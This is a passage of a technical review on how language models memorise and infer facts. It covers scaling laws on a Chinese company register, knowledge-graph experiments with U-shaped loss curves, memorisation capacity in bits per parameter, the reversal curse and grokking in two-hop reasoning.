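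The correct answer is suspicious because two businesses will not share a longitude to thirteen decimal places just by being close together. One unit in the thirteenth place is about a hundred-millionth of a metre. More likely, the software that turned addresses into coordinates assigned both firms the same default point. If so, the model learned a real regularity in the table, but one that comes from a quirk of the software and has little to do with geography.

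The table records registered capital as a power of ten. The model answered ¥10^4 for fruit shops and ¥10^8 for investment and finance companies. It was right in two of the four cases and too low by a factor of ten in the other two.

It got all seven company types right, which takes slightly more than copying. The travel agency's name contains "Co., Ltd.", but the correct type is "LLC Branch", so the word "Branch" has to take precedence. The hotel's name contains no legal form, and the model could use that absence as a clue.

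In each case, the model gives a value that was common among training companies with similar names. This is statistical generalisation, and its errors are those we would expect from the clues.

The published examples cover 17 companies, three of them from the training data. Judging by their names, 15 are in Hunan and two in Beijing. If the whole table is this concentrated, place names are an unusually easy clue. In their capacity experiments, Lu and colleagues sampled companies and used all the facts about each one. If they did the same here, ten million facts would cover about 480,000 companies. Hunan has just over a hundred counties and districts, so the model would have been trained on thousands of companies from most of them. Further improvement would have to come from rarer clues, such as the names of townships, chains and parent firms.

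Chains also make it unclear whether the facts about a withheld company were unseen. Lu and colleagues withheld companies by name, and they don't describe checking whether branches of the same firm appeared in both the training and withheld data. A withheld branch could have the same type, registration authority and legal representative as a branch in the training data.

### Accuracy by attribute

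Lu and colleagues measured accuracy on each attribute with the 44-million-parameter model, trained on ten million facts. Accuracy was above zero for most attributes. Their bar chart has no printed values, but the bars seem to be ordered by score. The identification numbers and the representative's name come first, followed by dates, coordinates, registered capital, the registration authority and the district code. The seven categories come last. A 30-million-parameter model gave similar results.

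Overall, the largest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gave the exact value for 30.43% of unseen facts after training from a random start on 4.3 million facts. If every attribute has the same number of test facts, a model that always got the seven categories right and everything else wrong would score 33%. Three of those categories appear twice, once as text and once as a code, so only four are distinct. The largest model could therefore have averaged 30% by inferring a few attributes often and the rest almost never.

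A model can also do well on a category without using the name. If 90% of the companies were open, a model that always answered "open" would be right 90% of the time. Lu and colleagues attribute generalisation to the correlation between names and values, but they give no baseline for always choosing the most common value. The cases above show that the models do use names, but how much of the accuracy comes from names is unknown.

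Lu and colleagues also found that the attributes the model memorised best were the ones it predicted best for unseen companies. They explain this by a strong link between name and value, which makes both tasks easier. This is plausible, but the measurement itself creates part of the relationship. The memorisation rate is the share of training facts for which the model gives the exact value, whether it stored the fact or guessed it. A model that can guess an attribute correctly for 95% of new companies will have a memorisation rate of about 95% for that attribute even if it has stored nothing about individual companies.

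Guessing must account for many of the correct answers. The 44-million-parameter model could accurately memorise fewer than a million facts, even with about a thousand epochs of training. Trained on ten million facts, a model of this size still gave the right value for roughly 40% or more of them, several times as many as it could memorise.

How easily a model memorises an attribute also depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 facts per attribute, a 30-million-parameter model memorised longitudes better than credit numbers or representatives' names. With 200,000 facts the order reversed, and a model of the same size memorised 20.9% of longitudes, 30.7% of credit numbers and 38.9% of names. So memorisation and generalisation are broadly correlated across attributes, but no single ranking of attributes by difficulty explains the correlation.

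### Starting from a pre-trained model

Lu and colleagues repeated the 0.5-billion-parameter run with a model that already had Qwen's general pre-training. Both versions memorised all 4.3 million training facts. Accuracy on unseen facts was 32.64% for the pre-trained model and 30.43% for the randomly initialised one.

This gain of 2.2 percentage points is surprisingly small, because the pre-training data presumably included a lot of text about Chinese cities and types of business, and possibly about some of the test companies, whose details are public. A model may be able to learn nearly everything that names reveal about these attributes from 4.3 million facts alone, or training on the table may have erased much of the earlier knowledge. In a separate test, Lu and colleagues trained a 30-million-parameter model on 200,000 facts about one attribute and then on 200,000 about another. Its memorisation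 rate for the earlier facts fell to between 0 and 0.1%.

The gain might also be partly due to chance. Lu and colleagues report one run of each kind and do not give the number of test facts. A difference of 2.2 points would be more than three standard errors with 10,000 independent test facts, but about one with 1,000. Facts about the same company are not independent, which increases the uncertainty.

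### The fitted law

To study scaling, Lu and colleagues trained models with 44 million and 97 million parameters on up to about 12 million facts and measured the loss on unseen facts. For each model they fitted

L(D) = D_c · D^(α_D)

where D is the number of training facts and D_c and α_D are constants. The loss falls with more data only if α_D is negative. Kaplan's data law has the same shape but uses the symbols differently. In Kaplan's formula the exponent is positive and D_c is a number of tokens, whereas here D_c is the loss that the formula predicts for a single training fact.

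Lu and colleagues did not publish a value for either constant, so readers cannot compare the exponent with Kaplan's. Their description of the law as "highly similar" to Kaplan's can only refer to its general shape.

The evidence that the curve follows a power law is also limited. The charts use ordinary axes, so readers cannot see whether the points would form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Lu and colleagues do not measure how well the formula fits or compare it with other formulas. Over a short range, the alternatives look much the same. For example, if the loss is 2.00 nats with one million facts and 1.22 with 12 million, a power law with an exponent of −0.2 passes through both points, and so does a loss that falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of facts. The two curves differ by less than 0.05 nats between those points, but at 570 million facts the power law predicts a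 loss of 0.56 nats and the logarithmic curve predicts zero.

The formula has no minimum loss above zero, although many of the values cannot be guessed. Lu and colleagues do not state whether the curves cover all 21 attributes or how they averaged the loss. If they pooled the attributes and averaged over tokens, as is usual, long values count for more than short ones. Based on the average lengths they list, identification numbers and coordinates make up about half of the tokens in a company's values. The seven categorical attributes are a third of the facts but make up only a fifth of the tokens.

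The floor could then be substantial. Suppose half the tokens in the identification numbers are random digits, making up about a tenth of all tokens. A model's loss on each is at best ln 10, or 2.30 nats, on average, so they add about 0.24 nats to the average loss however much data the model has. The last digits of most coordinates would raise the floor further. Adding another identification number to the table would make the curve look flatter without changing what the model learns about towns or fruit shops.

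The scales of the charts suggest two further differences from pre-training. The vertical axis runs from 0.5 to 2.5 nats for the smaller model and from 1.0 to 3.0 for the larger. A range this wide suggests a much steeper fall than Kaplan's data law, under which ten times the data cuts the loss by a fifth. The larger model may also have predicted unseen facts worse, since its range is higher, whereas pre-training loss falls as models grow. Overfitting could explain this, because a model that trains on the same facts for many epochs can become too confident about new ones, and a larger model can do so sooner. Kaplan and colleagues stopped each run before it overfit, but Lu and colleagues give neither a stopping rule nor a number of epochs for these runs.

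The result therefore supports only one of the five possible meanings of "similar scaling", the same functional form, and supports it weakly. Lu and colleagues did not fit a floor or a law in model size. They measured accuracy on each attribute at only one amount of training data, so their results don't show whether models give more correct answers as the loss falls. A shared functional form is not enough to support their conclusion that models learn facts through a mechanism similar to that of general pre-training.

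Much of this would take little work to check. Researchers could fit each attribute separately, with and without a floor, and see whether the exponents match. The theory of rare patterns predicts that they will differ if the clues for some attributes are rarer than for others. Lu and colleagues released their code but not their models, and the table belongs to INTSIG, so an outside group might need another register.

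### Memorisation follows other laws

The evidence for Lu and colleagues' laws of memorisation is stronger. They define a model's fact capacity as the largest number of training facts for which it gives the exact value at least 95% of the time. With the number of epochs fixed, capacity grew linearly with non-embedding parameters. A line fitted to models with at most 38.6 million such parameters correctly predicted the capacity of one with 308 million, eight times as many. They found the same pattern at 50 and 200 epochs on the company table, and at 100 epochs on Wikidata, a public database of facts.

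Capacity also grows with training time, but only up to a limit:

C = C* − α_E · exp(−β_E · epochs)

C* is the capacity after unlimited training, and α_E and β_E are constants. Lu and colleagues tested the limit by training models on 10% more facts than C*. Even after 3,000 epochs, the models could not memorise them all to the 95% standard.

Lu and colleagues extended the line for Wikidata and estimated that a model would need about 1,000 billion non-embedding parameters to memorise all 15 billion Wikidata facts in 100 epochs. The estimate is rough because that is more than 3,000 times the size of their largest model. They take it as a reason to let models look facts up in an external source.

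Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity in bits instead of facts. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, plus a working city determined by the employer. Each person's record contains about 47.6 bits of information, excluding the name. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and about 1 bit after 100. The 2-bit figure held across a wide range of model sizes and shapes. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

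When seven-eighths of the training tokens were useless text, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Adding a special token to the start of the useful text reduced the drop to a factor of two.

In this invented world, a new person's name gives no clue to anything else, so a model's loss on a new person cannot fall below 47.6 bits, or 33 nats, however many biographies it learns. A random birth date in Allen-Zhu and Li's data is one of 67,200 possibilities, so it takes 16 bits to store, or eight parameters at 2 bits each. In the company table, names carry information, and if a company's name almost always reveals its type, storing the type takes a small fraction of a bit because the model only has to record the exceptions. In general, the number of bits a model must store about a fact equals the loss, in bits, it would have had on that fact without training on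 it. Patterns therefore both reduce the loss on unseen facts and free capacity, which may be the main reason why the attributes that are easy to memorise are also easy to infer.

The two capacity estimates differ. Lu and colleagues' figure for Wikidata is equivalent to 67 parameters per fact, or 67 bits at the one bit per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found for 100 exposures. Identifying an item chosen at random from 100 million takes only 27 bits. Lu and colleagues use a stricter standard, counting a fact only if the model has fully learned it. They also use networks with gated layers, which Allen-Zhu and Li found to reduce capacity by a factor of about 1.3 at 100 exposures. The rest of the gap may come from extrapolating the line so far.

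*Cram Less to Fit More* reports that models recall fewer facts than their capacity allows whenever the training facts contain more information than the model can hold, and that the shortfall is worse when some facts appear much more often than others. The 44-million-parameter model trained on ten million company facts was probably given more than it could hold, so its memorisation rate may understate what it could have stored from a smaller table.

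Lu and colleagues' laws apply to facts rather than to text in general. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites them but distinguishes them from laws for verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces a passage word for word. It also cites an earlier finding that the rate of verbatim memorisation in pre-trained models grows with the logarithm of model size.

### Facts that follow from other facts

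If a model could derive one fact from another, it would not need to store both. But Lu and colleagues' models saved no capacity when some facts were reversals of others or could be derived from them, even after 1,000 epochs, by which point memorisation had almost stopped improving.

A 41-million-parameter model trained on 200,000 facts in each direction, for example from a company to its legal representative and from a person to the company they represent. When it learned both directions together, its memorisation rate was less than half its rate on either direction alone. The rate for both directions together was about the same when the reversed facts came from a different set of companies.

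The result was the same for facts that follow by subtraction. A 30-million-parameter model learned 200,000 company longitudes and 200,000 differences in longitude between pairs of companies. It memorised them about as well as when the differences were between other companies. The same was true of founding dates and the gaps between them.

A 20-million-parameter model did, however, memorise correlated attributes of a company better when it learned them together than when it learned either alone. This was true of company types and their codes, and of representatives' titles and their codes. Pairing representative's name with longitude or founding date had no such benefit. In each helpful pair, the model recalls both attributes from the same company name. A short list of matching types and codes covers every company, so once the model has worked out the type, it has almost nothing more to memorise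 to give the code.

These tests are indirect evidence about inference, because they measure storage and the models were trained on both members of every pair. A model might be able to reverse a fact and still store the reversal separately because training rewards this. The models were also tiny. Those with 30 million and 41 million parameters had only three layers in which to look up two longitudes and subtract one from the other before writing anything. Larger models might manage this. A direct test would withhold the reversed or derived facts and ask for them, as research on the "reversal curse" does.

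Even so, the tests indicate that the power law describes how well models learn which names go with which values. The models showed no sign of working out one company's facts from facts about another, except through shared patterns in their names. For an unseen company they had only the name to work from, so the link between types and codes could help only after they had guessed the type from the name. To measure how the loss falls when the clues are other facts about the same entity, an experiment would have to withhold single fields from companies the model otherwise knows.

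## Missing links in knowledge graphs and the best model size

*Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Generalization?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case to the company register. Every entity appeared in the training data, but its name carried no information about it, so the models could infer a missing fact only from other facts. In this setting, test loss fell with model size up to a point and then rose.

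### Triples without names

A knowledge graph is a set of facts stored as triples of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity). Wang and colleagues removed some triples from a graph, trained models from scratch on only the remaining ones, and tested the models on those they had removed. For example, if a graph records that A is B's father and B is C's father, a model might infer that A is C's grandfather. The models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps, so this is a test of implicit reasoning.

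Random ID numbers replaced the names of all entities and relations, and the models processed these numbers character by character. For example, one triple links the genre "drama film" to the film *American History X* through a relation for Netflix titles. The models received it only as (1254, 22, 765), in which nothing indicates that 765 is a film.

The test had 1,000 questions with ten options each, one of them correct, so guessing scores 10%. The test loss depends on the probability of the correct tail among everything the model could have written, not just the ten options. If a genre has 50 equally likely films, the loss on any one of them cannot fall below ln 50, or 3.9 nats. A model that reached this minimum could still answer every ten-option question correctly.

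The real graph in the study is FB15K-237, a standard benchmark drawn from the public database Freebase, with 14,505 entities, 237 relations and 310,116 triples. *Low-rank Tensor Learning with Nonconvex Overlapped Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2022) explains that the benchmark leaves out near-duplicate and inverse relations, so a model cannot find a missing link just by reversing a training triple. Some missing links follow logically from the other triples, but a model has to infer others from statistical patterns.

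To control this, the researchers also generated synthetic graphs. They first drew random rules of two to four steps. A rule might be that if a place neighbours another place in some region, it is in that region too. They then added entities one at a time, favouring links to entities that already had many, which produces a few heavily connected hubs, as in real graphs. At regular intervals they added every link that the rules implied. Finally, they sampled the training triples and chose test links that all followed from them. The models never saw the rules and had to learn them from repeated examples.

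The models follow the Llama design and range from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters. These counts match the layers alone, without the embedding tables, which are tiny because the models need only a few characters.

### A loss curve that turns upwards

On FB15K-237, the training loss fell steadily as models grew, but the test loss fell to a minimum and then rose. Wang and colleagues summed this up on slides for a 2025 workshop as "U-shaped instead of power law!" Accuracy also dropped slightly for the larger models.

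The loss curve is stronger evidence that the trend reverses beyond some model size than that larger models give more wrong answers, because loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two models both pick the right option 70% of the time. The first gives the right option a probability of 0.7 when it picks correctly and 0.1 when it doesn't, for an average loss of 0.94 nats. The second gives it 0.99 and 0.001, for an average loss of 2.08 nats. Overfitting can make a large model overconfident in this way. Accuracy also drops slightly, but with 1,000 questions an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so this is weak evidence by itself.

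On the synthetic graphs, larger models did best in short training runs. The best size shrank as training went on and settled after about 4,000 steps, while the lowest loss that any size reached stayed about the same. Wang and colleagues infer that the graph sets a cap on performance that more training or parameters can't raise. The cap is well short of perfect performance, even though every test link follows from the training triples. One reason is that a model has to learn the rules from a limited set of examples, which also fit some wrong rules.

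They then varied one property of the graphs at a time:

| Property varied | Range | Effect on the best model size | Effect on the best performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples | 10,000 to 100,000 | Larger | Better |
| Relations | 10 to 100 | Larger | Generally better |
| Rules | 5 to 50 | No clear effect | Best at 20 |
| Ratio of implied to other triples | 0.1 to 0.9 | Larger at first, then flat | Better at first, then flat |
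| Entities, with triples in proportion | 1,000 to 10,000 | Larger | Worse |

Two of these rows show how the loss on unseen facts changes when the number of training triples grows from 10,000 to 100,000. In one, the entities stayed the same, so the number of triples per entity rose from one to ten, and the models inferred missing links better. In the other, the number of entities also grew tenfold, so each still had ten triples, and the models did worse. Part of the increase in loss comes from having more entities to choose from, since a blind guess among ten times as many has a loss 2.3 nats higher. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to ambiguity, because these graphs had only five rules and ten relations to distinguish many more entities. They did not fit a law in the number of triples, which would have to specify whether the extra facts concern entities the model already knows.

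Extra relations helped even when no rule used them. With few relations, many coincidences look like rules, and adding more makes the real rules easier to distinguish from the coincidences.

The row on rules is the most surprising, because a graph with 50 rules did not need a larger model than one with five. The best size increased with the number of entities and links, which suggests that it depends mainly on how much there is to memorise rather than how hard the reasoning is.

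### Graph search entropy

To predict the best model size, Wang and colleagues defined a measure of a graph's complexity called graph search entropy. It is the number of entities multiplied by the information, in bits, that a random walk along the links can produce per step.

The calculation starts with the entities, using a matrix A with one row and one column for each. An entry is 1 if a link leads from the row's entity to the column's, and 0 otherwise. The number of different walks with n steps grows roughly as λ^n, where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. Choosing one of these walks uniformly at random produces log₂ λ bits per step, the most any random walk on the graph can produce. If every entity has eight outgoing links, for example, λ is 8 and each step produces three bits.

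The next part concerns the relations. The random walk that reaches this maximum goes from entity i to entity j with probability

A_ij ψ_j / (λ ψ_i),

where ψ is the eigenvector belonging to λ. It favours entities with many onward routes. At each entity, add up the probabilities of all the links that share a relation, and compute the entropy of the result. The average over all entities, weighted by how often the walk visits them, is the relation entropy H_r. It is zero if every entity's links all have the same relation, and two bits if the walk always has four equally likely relations to choose from.

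The graph search entropy is then

H(G) = N_e (log₂ λ + H_r),

where N_e is the number of entities. Take a graph with 10,000 entities, λ = 20 and H_r = 2 bits. Log₂ 20 is 4.32, so each entity contributes 6.32 bits and the total is about 63,000 bits.

Across the synthetic graphs, the best model size rose linearly with this measure, and the linear fit accounts for 85% of the variance (R² = 0.85). Each extra bit went with about 124 extra parameters, or 0.008 bits per parameter. If the line passes through zero, this gives 7.8 million parameters for the example, which is between two of the model sizes in the study, 5.3 and 10.5 million.

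The researchers fitted the line without FB15K-237, and that graph's best model size fell close to the prediction. This is a useful check, but it covers only one real graph. The measure is also somewhat arbitrary. When only one relation links two entities, the next entity on a walk determines the relation, so adding H_r counts the same information twice. Graphs with more entities or more triples also had larger best model sizes, so a simple count of either would probably have predicted part of the trend.

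Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could extract a knowledge graph from a pre-training corpus, compute its entropy and use that to choose a model size. At 6.32 bits per entity, the best size for a graph with 100 million entities would be 78 billion parameters. This estimate extrapolates from FB15K-237 to a graph with nearly 7,000 times as many entities, and to text in which names do carry clues. Wang and colleagues warn that their results do not apply directly to pre-training on ordinary text.

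### How the claim changed

The first version of the paper, from April 2025, presented the U-shape as its main finding and argued that larger models could reason worse because they memorised too much. In a talk from March 2026, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang (2026) instead asked how small a model can be and still infer as well as the data allow. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which has the same title as the talk, refers to a "minimal sufficient capacity" for implicit reasoning. It keeps the figure of 0.008 bits per parameter, now as the most that a model of the best size can handle.

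The new definition uses early stopping, which means keeping the model from the point in training where its test loss was lowest. For each size, Wang and colleagues take the lowest test loss reached within a given number of steps. They define the optimal size as the smallest one whose lowest loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best result at any size. A much larger model can be worse, equally good or slightly better without changing the optimal size, so the 2026 claim could be true even if the U-shape turned out to be an artefact of training.

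It could also be true under an ordinary scaling law. In Hoffmann's formula, the penalty for a finite model is 406.4/N^0.34. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1 nats, the smallest sufficient model has about 41 billion parameters, and with ε = 0.05 it has about 316 billion. The "minimum sufficient size" therefore depends heavily on the tolerance if the curve is a smooth power law, but would hardly depend on it if the curve had a sharp corner. To show that the size is a property of the graph, one would have to vary ε and measure how much the size changes.

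Two theorems accompany the new claim. According to one, the optimal model size converges as the training budget grows. The proof assumes that all smaller models remain worse by a fixed margin however long they train, and the result follows quickly from that assumption.

The other, which Wang presented informally in the talk, states that the optimal size is proportional to graph search entropy, up to constants. It makes three assumptions. Entities have random IDs, so what a model learns about one does not shorten the description of another. Each parameter holds a limited number of bits. The model can represent the probabilities of each entity's possible tails with a number of parameters that grows in line with their entropy. The lower bound follows because a model with too few parameters cannot hold the information for every entity. For the upper bound, Wang and colleagues construct a one-layer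 transformer that looks up a stored answer for each entity.

This construction does no reasoning, since it has no rules and doesn't combine facts. A model that had learned the rule for grandfathers could derive them from the stored fathers instead of storing them separately, but the first assumption excludes this saving. Entropy is also a questionable measure of how much a model needs to store. If an entity's tail is equally likely to be any of 10,000 others, its entropy is as high as it can be, yet a model can predict the tail as well as possible without storing anything about that entity. The theorem makes a linear relationship more plausible for lookup tables, but it doesn't explain the figure of 124 parameters per bit or why larger models would do worse.

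### Repetition without weight decay

The loss may have risen because the models overfit their training data. Each step processed 1,024 triples, so 10,000 steps amount to about 33 epochs on FB15K-237 and 102 epochs on a synthetic graph with 100,000 triples. The largest model had over 4,000 parameters for every triple in FB15K-237. Wang and colleagues also set weight decay to zero. Weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at each step, which discourages overfitting.

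They defend the repetition by arguing that a real corpus also states the same fact many times. But a real corpus varies the wording and the surrounding text, whereas these models were trained on identical strings.

Ordinary text shows a similar turn under similar conditions. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs for each. They then tuned weight decay as well, and the best values were between 0.8 and 3.2. Now the loss fell at every increase in size, following

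L(N) = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43,

with N in billions of parameters. There were only four sizes, so the exponent is uncertain, but the upturn was gone.

The same experiments suggest that the cap on performance doesn't depend on the data alone. With tuned weight decay, the predicted loss of an infinitely large model was 3.43 nats. Averaging the outputs of many 300-million-parameter models trained on the same tokens lowered the predicted limit to 3.34, and better settings lowered it to 3.27. The cap in Wang and colleagues' graphs may also depend on how they trained their models.

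Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the effect of repetition more directly. They trained hundreds of models on web text for up to 16 epochs and added a penalty to Hoffmann's formula. In its simplest form the penalty is

P · R · N/U,

where R is the number of extra epochs, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and P a fitted constant. This term grows with model size while Hoffmann's size term A/N^α shrinks, so together they form a U. Setting the slope to zero gives the best size:

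N^(1+α) = αA·U/(P·R).

With α = 0.34, the best model size grows as the 0.75 power of the amount of unique data and shrinks as the same power of the number of extra epochs. The experiments on graphs found the same trends, with the best size increasing with more triples and decreasing with longer training. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%, which would make the best size about 2.5 times as large.

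By this formula, going from 4,000 to 10,000 training steps on a graph with 100,000 triples should halve the best model size, but Wang and colleagues found that the best size had stopped changing. Adjacent models in their main series differ in size by a factor of two, so they could have missed part of such a shift. The formula is also based on training for far fewer epochs, and Lovelace and colleagues caution against extending it to extreme repetition.

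Small models seem to need strong weight decay too. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), the best weight decay for a model with 30 million parameters was as high as 1.6 when training repeated the data many times. Using no weight decay was therefore probably a poor choice even for the smaller models trained on the graphs.

Evidence from FB15K-237 itself is more modest. Researchers usually test embedding models on this benchmark, which store a vector for each entity and score possible links. *Rethinking Generalization in Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2025) reports that penalties against overfitting improved every embedding model it tested. For a model called ComplEx, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the right answer's rank) rose from 0.350 to 0.371. In *Relations Are Channels* (2026), a different kind of embedding model did best with four components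 per relation and worse with 16. Language models are therefore not the only models with a best capacity on this graph, and penalties can reduce at least some of the overfitting. Loss on graphs also does not always fall and then rise as models grow. *Billion-Scale Graph Foundation Models* (2026) found that the loss of graph models fell predictably with both data and model size when the researchers stopped training early.

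The main evidence against blaming weight decay comes from *Too Big to Think* (Barron and White, 2025), which trained tiny transformers on sums and differences of single digits and withheld the four that combine 5 and 7. A model with about 1,460 parameters got all four right, while models with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million parameters got none. The pattern was the same when every model had a weight decay of 0.1. But 0.1 is far below the values that Kim and colleagues needed, and four expressions make a very small test. The small model also hadn't learned addition in general, since it got every sum involving numbers from 10 to 19 wrong. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Wang, Yue and colleagues) also used a weight decay of 0.1, on a task closer to the graphs, and found similar behaviour across model sizes.

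Overfitting to repeated triples is the most likely cause of the upturn, and stronger weight decay would probably weaken the upturn or move it to larger models. Rerunning the FB15K-237 models with weight decay tuned separately for each size would test this directly. If the U-shaped curve flattened out instead of turning up, the 2025 claim would be wrong, but the 2026 claim could still be right.

### Compared with smooth improvement

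Under Hoffmann's formula, a larger model always has a lower loss when the data is fixed. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that the formula cannot represent overfitting when a model's capacity exceeds its data, and that it does not distinguish new examples from repeated ones. The formula describes models trained in a single pass over plentiful text. The graph experiments fall outside that range, so their U-shape does not contradict smooth scaling in pre-training.

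The two can be consistent. Each graph has its own U-shaped curve, and adding triples about the same entities moved the minimum to larger models and lower losses. Someone who increased data and model size together would move from one minimum to the next and see steady improvement. The theory that larger models pick up rarer patterns also applies to models with ample data. The graph experiments do undermine the assumption that, whatever the training recipe, a larger model will infer more from a fixed set of facts. In the company register experiment, the larger of the two models seemed to have the higher loss on unseen facts, which hints at the same problem.

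The models also differed in depth, which could explain some of the irregularity in the best sizes. The 5.3-million-parameter model had eight layers, for example, while the 10.5-million-parameter model had four. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, by Yao, Du and colleagues, found that as the number of hops in a chain of facts increases, a model needs more layers and exponentially more training data.

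### What 0.008 bits per parameter measures

Allen-Zhu and Li's figure for memorisation is 2 bits per parameter, 250 times higher than the figure for reasoning. Wang concluded in the talk that reasoning is "far more data-demanding than knowledge memorization", but neither figure measures how much data is needed, and the two count different kinds of bits.

The 2-bit figure is a storage capacity for random facts. The 0.008 figure is the slope of a line through the best model sizes, and its bits describe one step of a random walk from each entity. This quantity changes little with the number of facts. Doubling every entity's links would double the number of facts to store, but it would also double λ, which raises log₂ λ by only one bit per entity.

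Suppose the graph with 10,000 entities in the earlier example has 100,000 triples, as most of the synthetic graphs did. Naming one of 10,000 entities takes 13.3 bits, so storing all the tails as if they were random would take about 1.3 million bits. The graph's search entropy is only 63,000 bits. With 7.8 million parameters, storing the tails comes to 0.17 bits per parameter, compared with 0.008 for the search entropy. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter is then about 12 times higher, rather than 250 times. The 1 bit they found after 100 exposures, which is close to the repetition here, is about 6 times higher.

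That remaining gap may exist because inference takes extra parameters, as Wang and colleagues believe. A simpler possible explanation is that the model with the lowest test loss may have many spare parameters, whereas a model at its capacity limit has none. The best model size for a graph depends on the whole training set-up, including the number of epochs and the weight decay, so we can't tell from it alone how many parameters a model needs to infer a fact.

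## Combining facts that were learned separately

If a model's training data states that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, it also implies that Barack's wife was born in 1964, so a model could in principle answer every question of this kind correctly. But in controlled experiments, models often fail to combine two facts even when they know both. Their success depends less on how many facts they have learned than on whether the same facts also appeared in combination during training.

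### The reversal curse

The simplest entailed fact is a known fact stated in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 models on invented statements that link a name to a description, such as the composer of a fictitious work. They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each paraphrased 30 times. When trained on the description-first facts, the largest, 175-billion-parameter model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names.

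For facts with the name first, the right name was no more probable given the description than a random name from the dataset, so the failure affects the loss as well as the accuracy. The result was the same at every model size tested, from 350 million parameters up. Increasing the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples did not help, and neither did adding other facts in both orders, from which a model could have learned that such statements are reversible.

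GPT-4 can reverse a statement that appears in its prompt, so its difficulty is in reversing facts stored in its parameters. Berglund and colleagues asked it to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, and it did so for 79% of them. When they gave it those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. They could not inspect GPT-4's training data, so the celebrity result is only suggestive.

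In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that training on every text both forwards and backwards, with names kept intact, makes models much better at recalling facts in the opposite order. The reversed text supplies the missing direction, so the model doesn't have to infer it. They argue that even trillions of tokens of ordinary text do not solve the problem because, under Zipf's law, most facts are rare, so many will appear in only one order.

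### Grokking and the ratio of chains to facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues studied two-hop questions like the one about Barack's wife in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). The entity that links the two facts, here Michelle, is called the bridge entity. They generated a random graph of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and a sample of two-hop questions with their answers. They chose 5% of the facts and left them out of all the training questions, so the model learned these facts only in isolation.

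In one run, the model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new questions, even though these only recombined facts it had practised chaining. After about 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these questions rose to nearly 100%. This delay between memorisation and generalisation is called grokking. The model's accuracy stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps, on questions built from facts it had learned only in isolation.

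The speed of grokking depended on the ratio of chained questions to single facts. At a ratio of 18, the model answered 96.7% of new questions before it had finished memorising the training data. When the researchers added entities, and therefore facts, but kept the ratio fixed, generalisation came no sooner relative to memorisation. The power law of Lu and colleagues, by contrast, relates loss to the number of facts.

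Wang, Yue and colleagues attribute the ratio's effect to how much the model has to store. At a ratio of 7.2, the 38,000 facts used in chains come with about 274,000 chained questions. A model that memorises everything must store 312,000 items, while a model that looks up two facts in turn needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 items. Training gradually favours the solution that stores less, and the difference in storage grows with the ratio. Stronger weight decay sped up this change, as expected if the explanation is right.

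The same kind of model does better when it can look up both facts in parallel. In a second task, it learned people's ages and had to judge which of two people was older. After grokking, it could also compare people whose ages had never been compared in training.

In a harder version, the researchers withheld some people's ages and gave the model only comparisons between these people and others. Such comparisons can determine an age, because someone older than one age group and younger than the group two above it must belong to the group in between. The model compared pairs of these people with 99.3% accuracy and could state most of their ages. Models trained from scratch can therefore infer facts that follow from their training data, at least when the data contains hundreds of thousands of suitable examples.

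### Why the second hop is harder

A transformer processes its input one layer at a time. In the grokked model, roughly the first five layers looked up the bridge entity and the last three used it to find the answer. A fact learned in isolation is stored in the lower layers. To use it as the second hop, the model needs another copy in the upper layers, and training doesn't push the model to store one unless the fact appears as a second hop in the training data.

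*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested separately whether models could use a fact as the first or second hop of a question. With enough training, the models could use a fact learned only in isolation as the first hop, but never as the second. When the researchers removed particular facts from the second hop of the training questions, the models failed on new questions that needed those facts there, although they could still use them as the first hop. The more often a fact had appeared as the second hop, the earlier in training the models could answer new questions that used it there.

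*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this asymmetry and examined what the upper layers learn. When a model trains on a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. A linear map reproduced that conversion almost perfectly. For a chained question, the upper layers have to look up another fact, which training on single facts never teaches them to do.

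One remedy is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers twice so that both hops use the same stored facts. Zhang and colleagues found that it could use isolated facts in either position. Wang, Yue and colleagues had also found that looping worked, though more slowly, with 12.6 chained questions per fact. But looping did not help when chains were scarce. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on about two chained sentences per fact for one set of entities and tested them on another. Neither a standard transformer nor a simple looped one answered more than 1.2% of the questions correctly.

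### Longer chains

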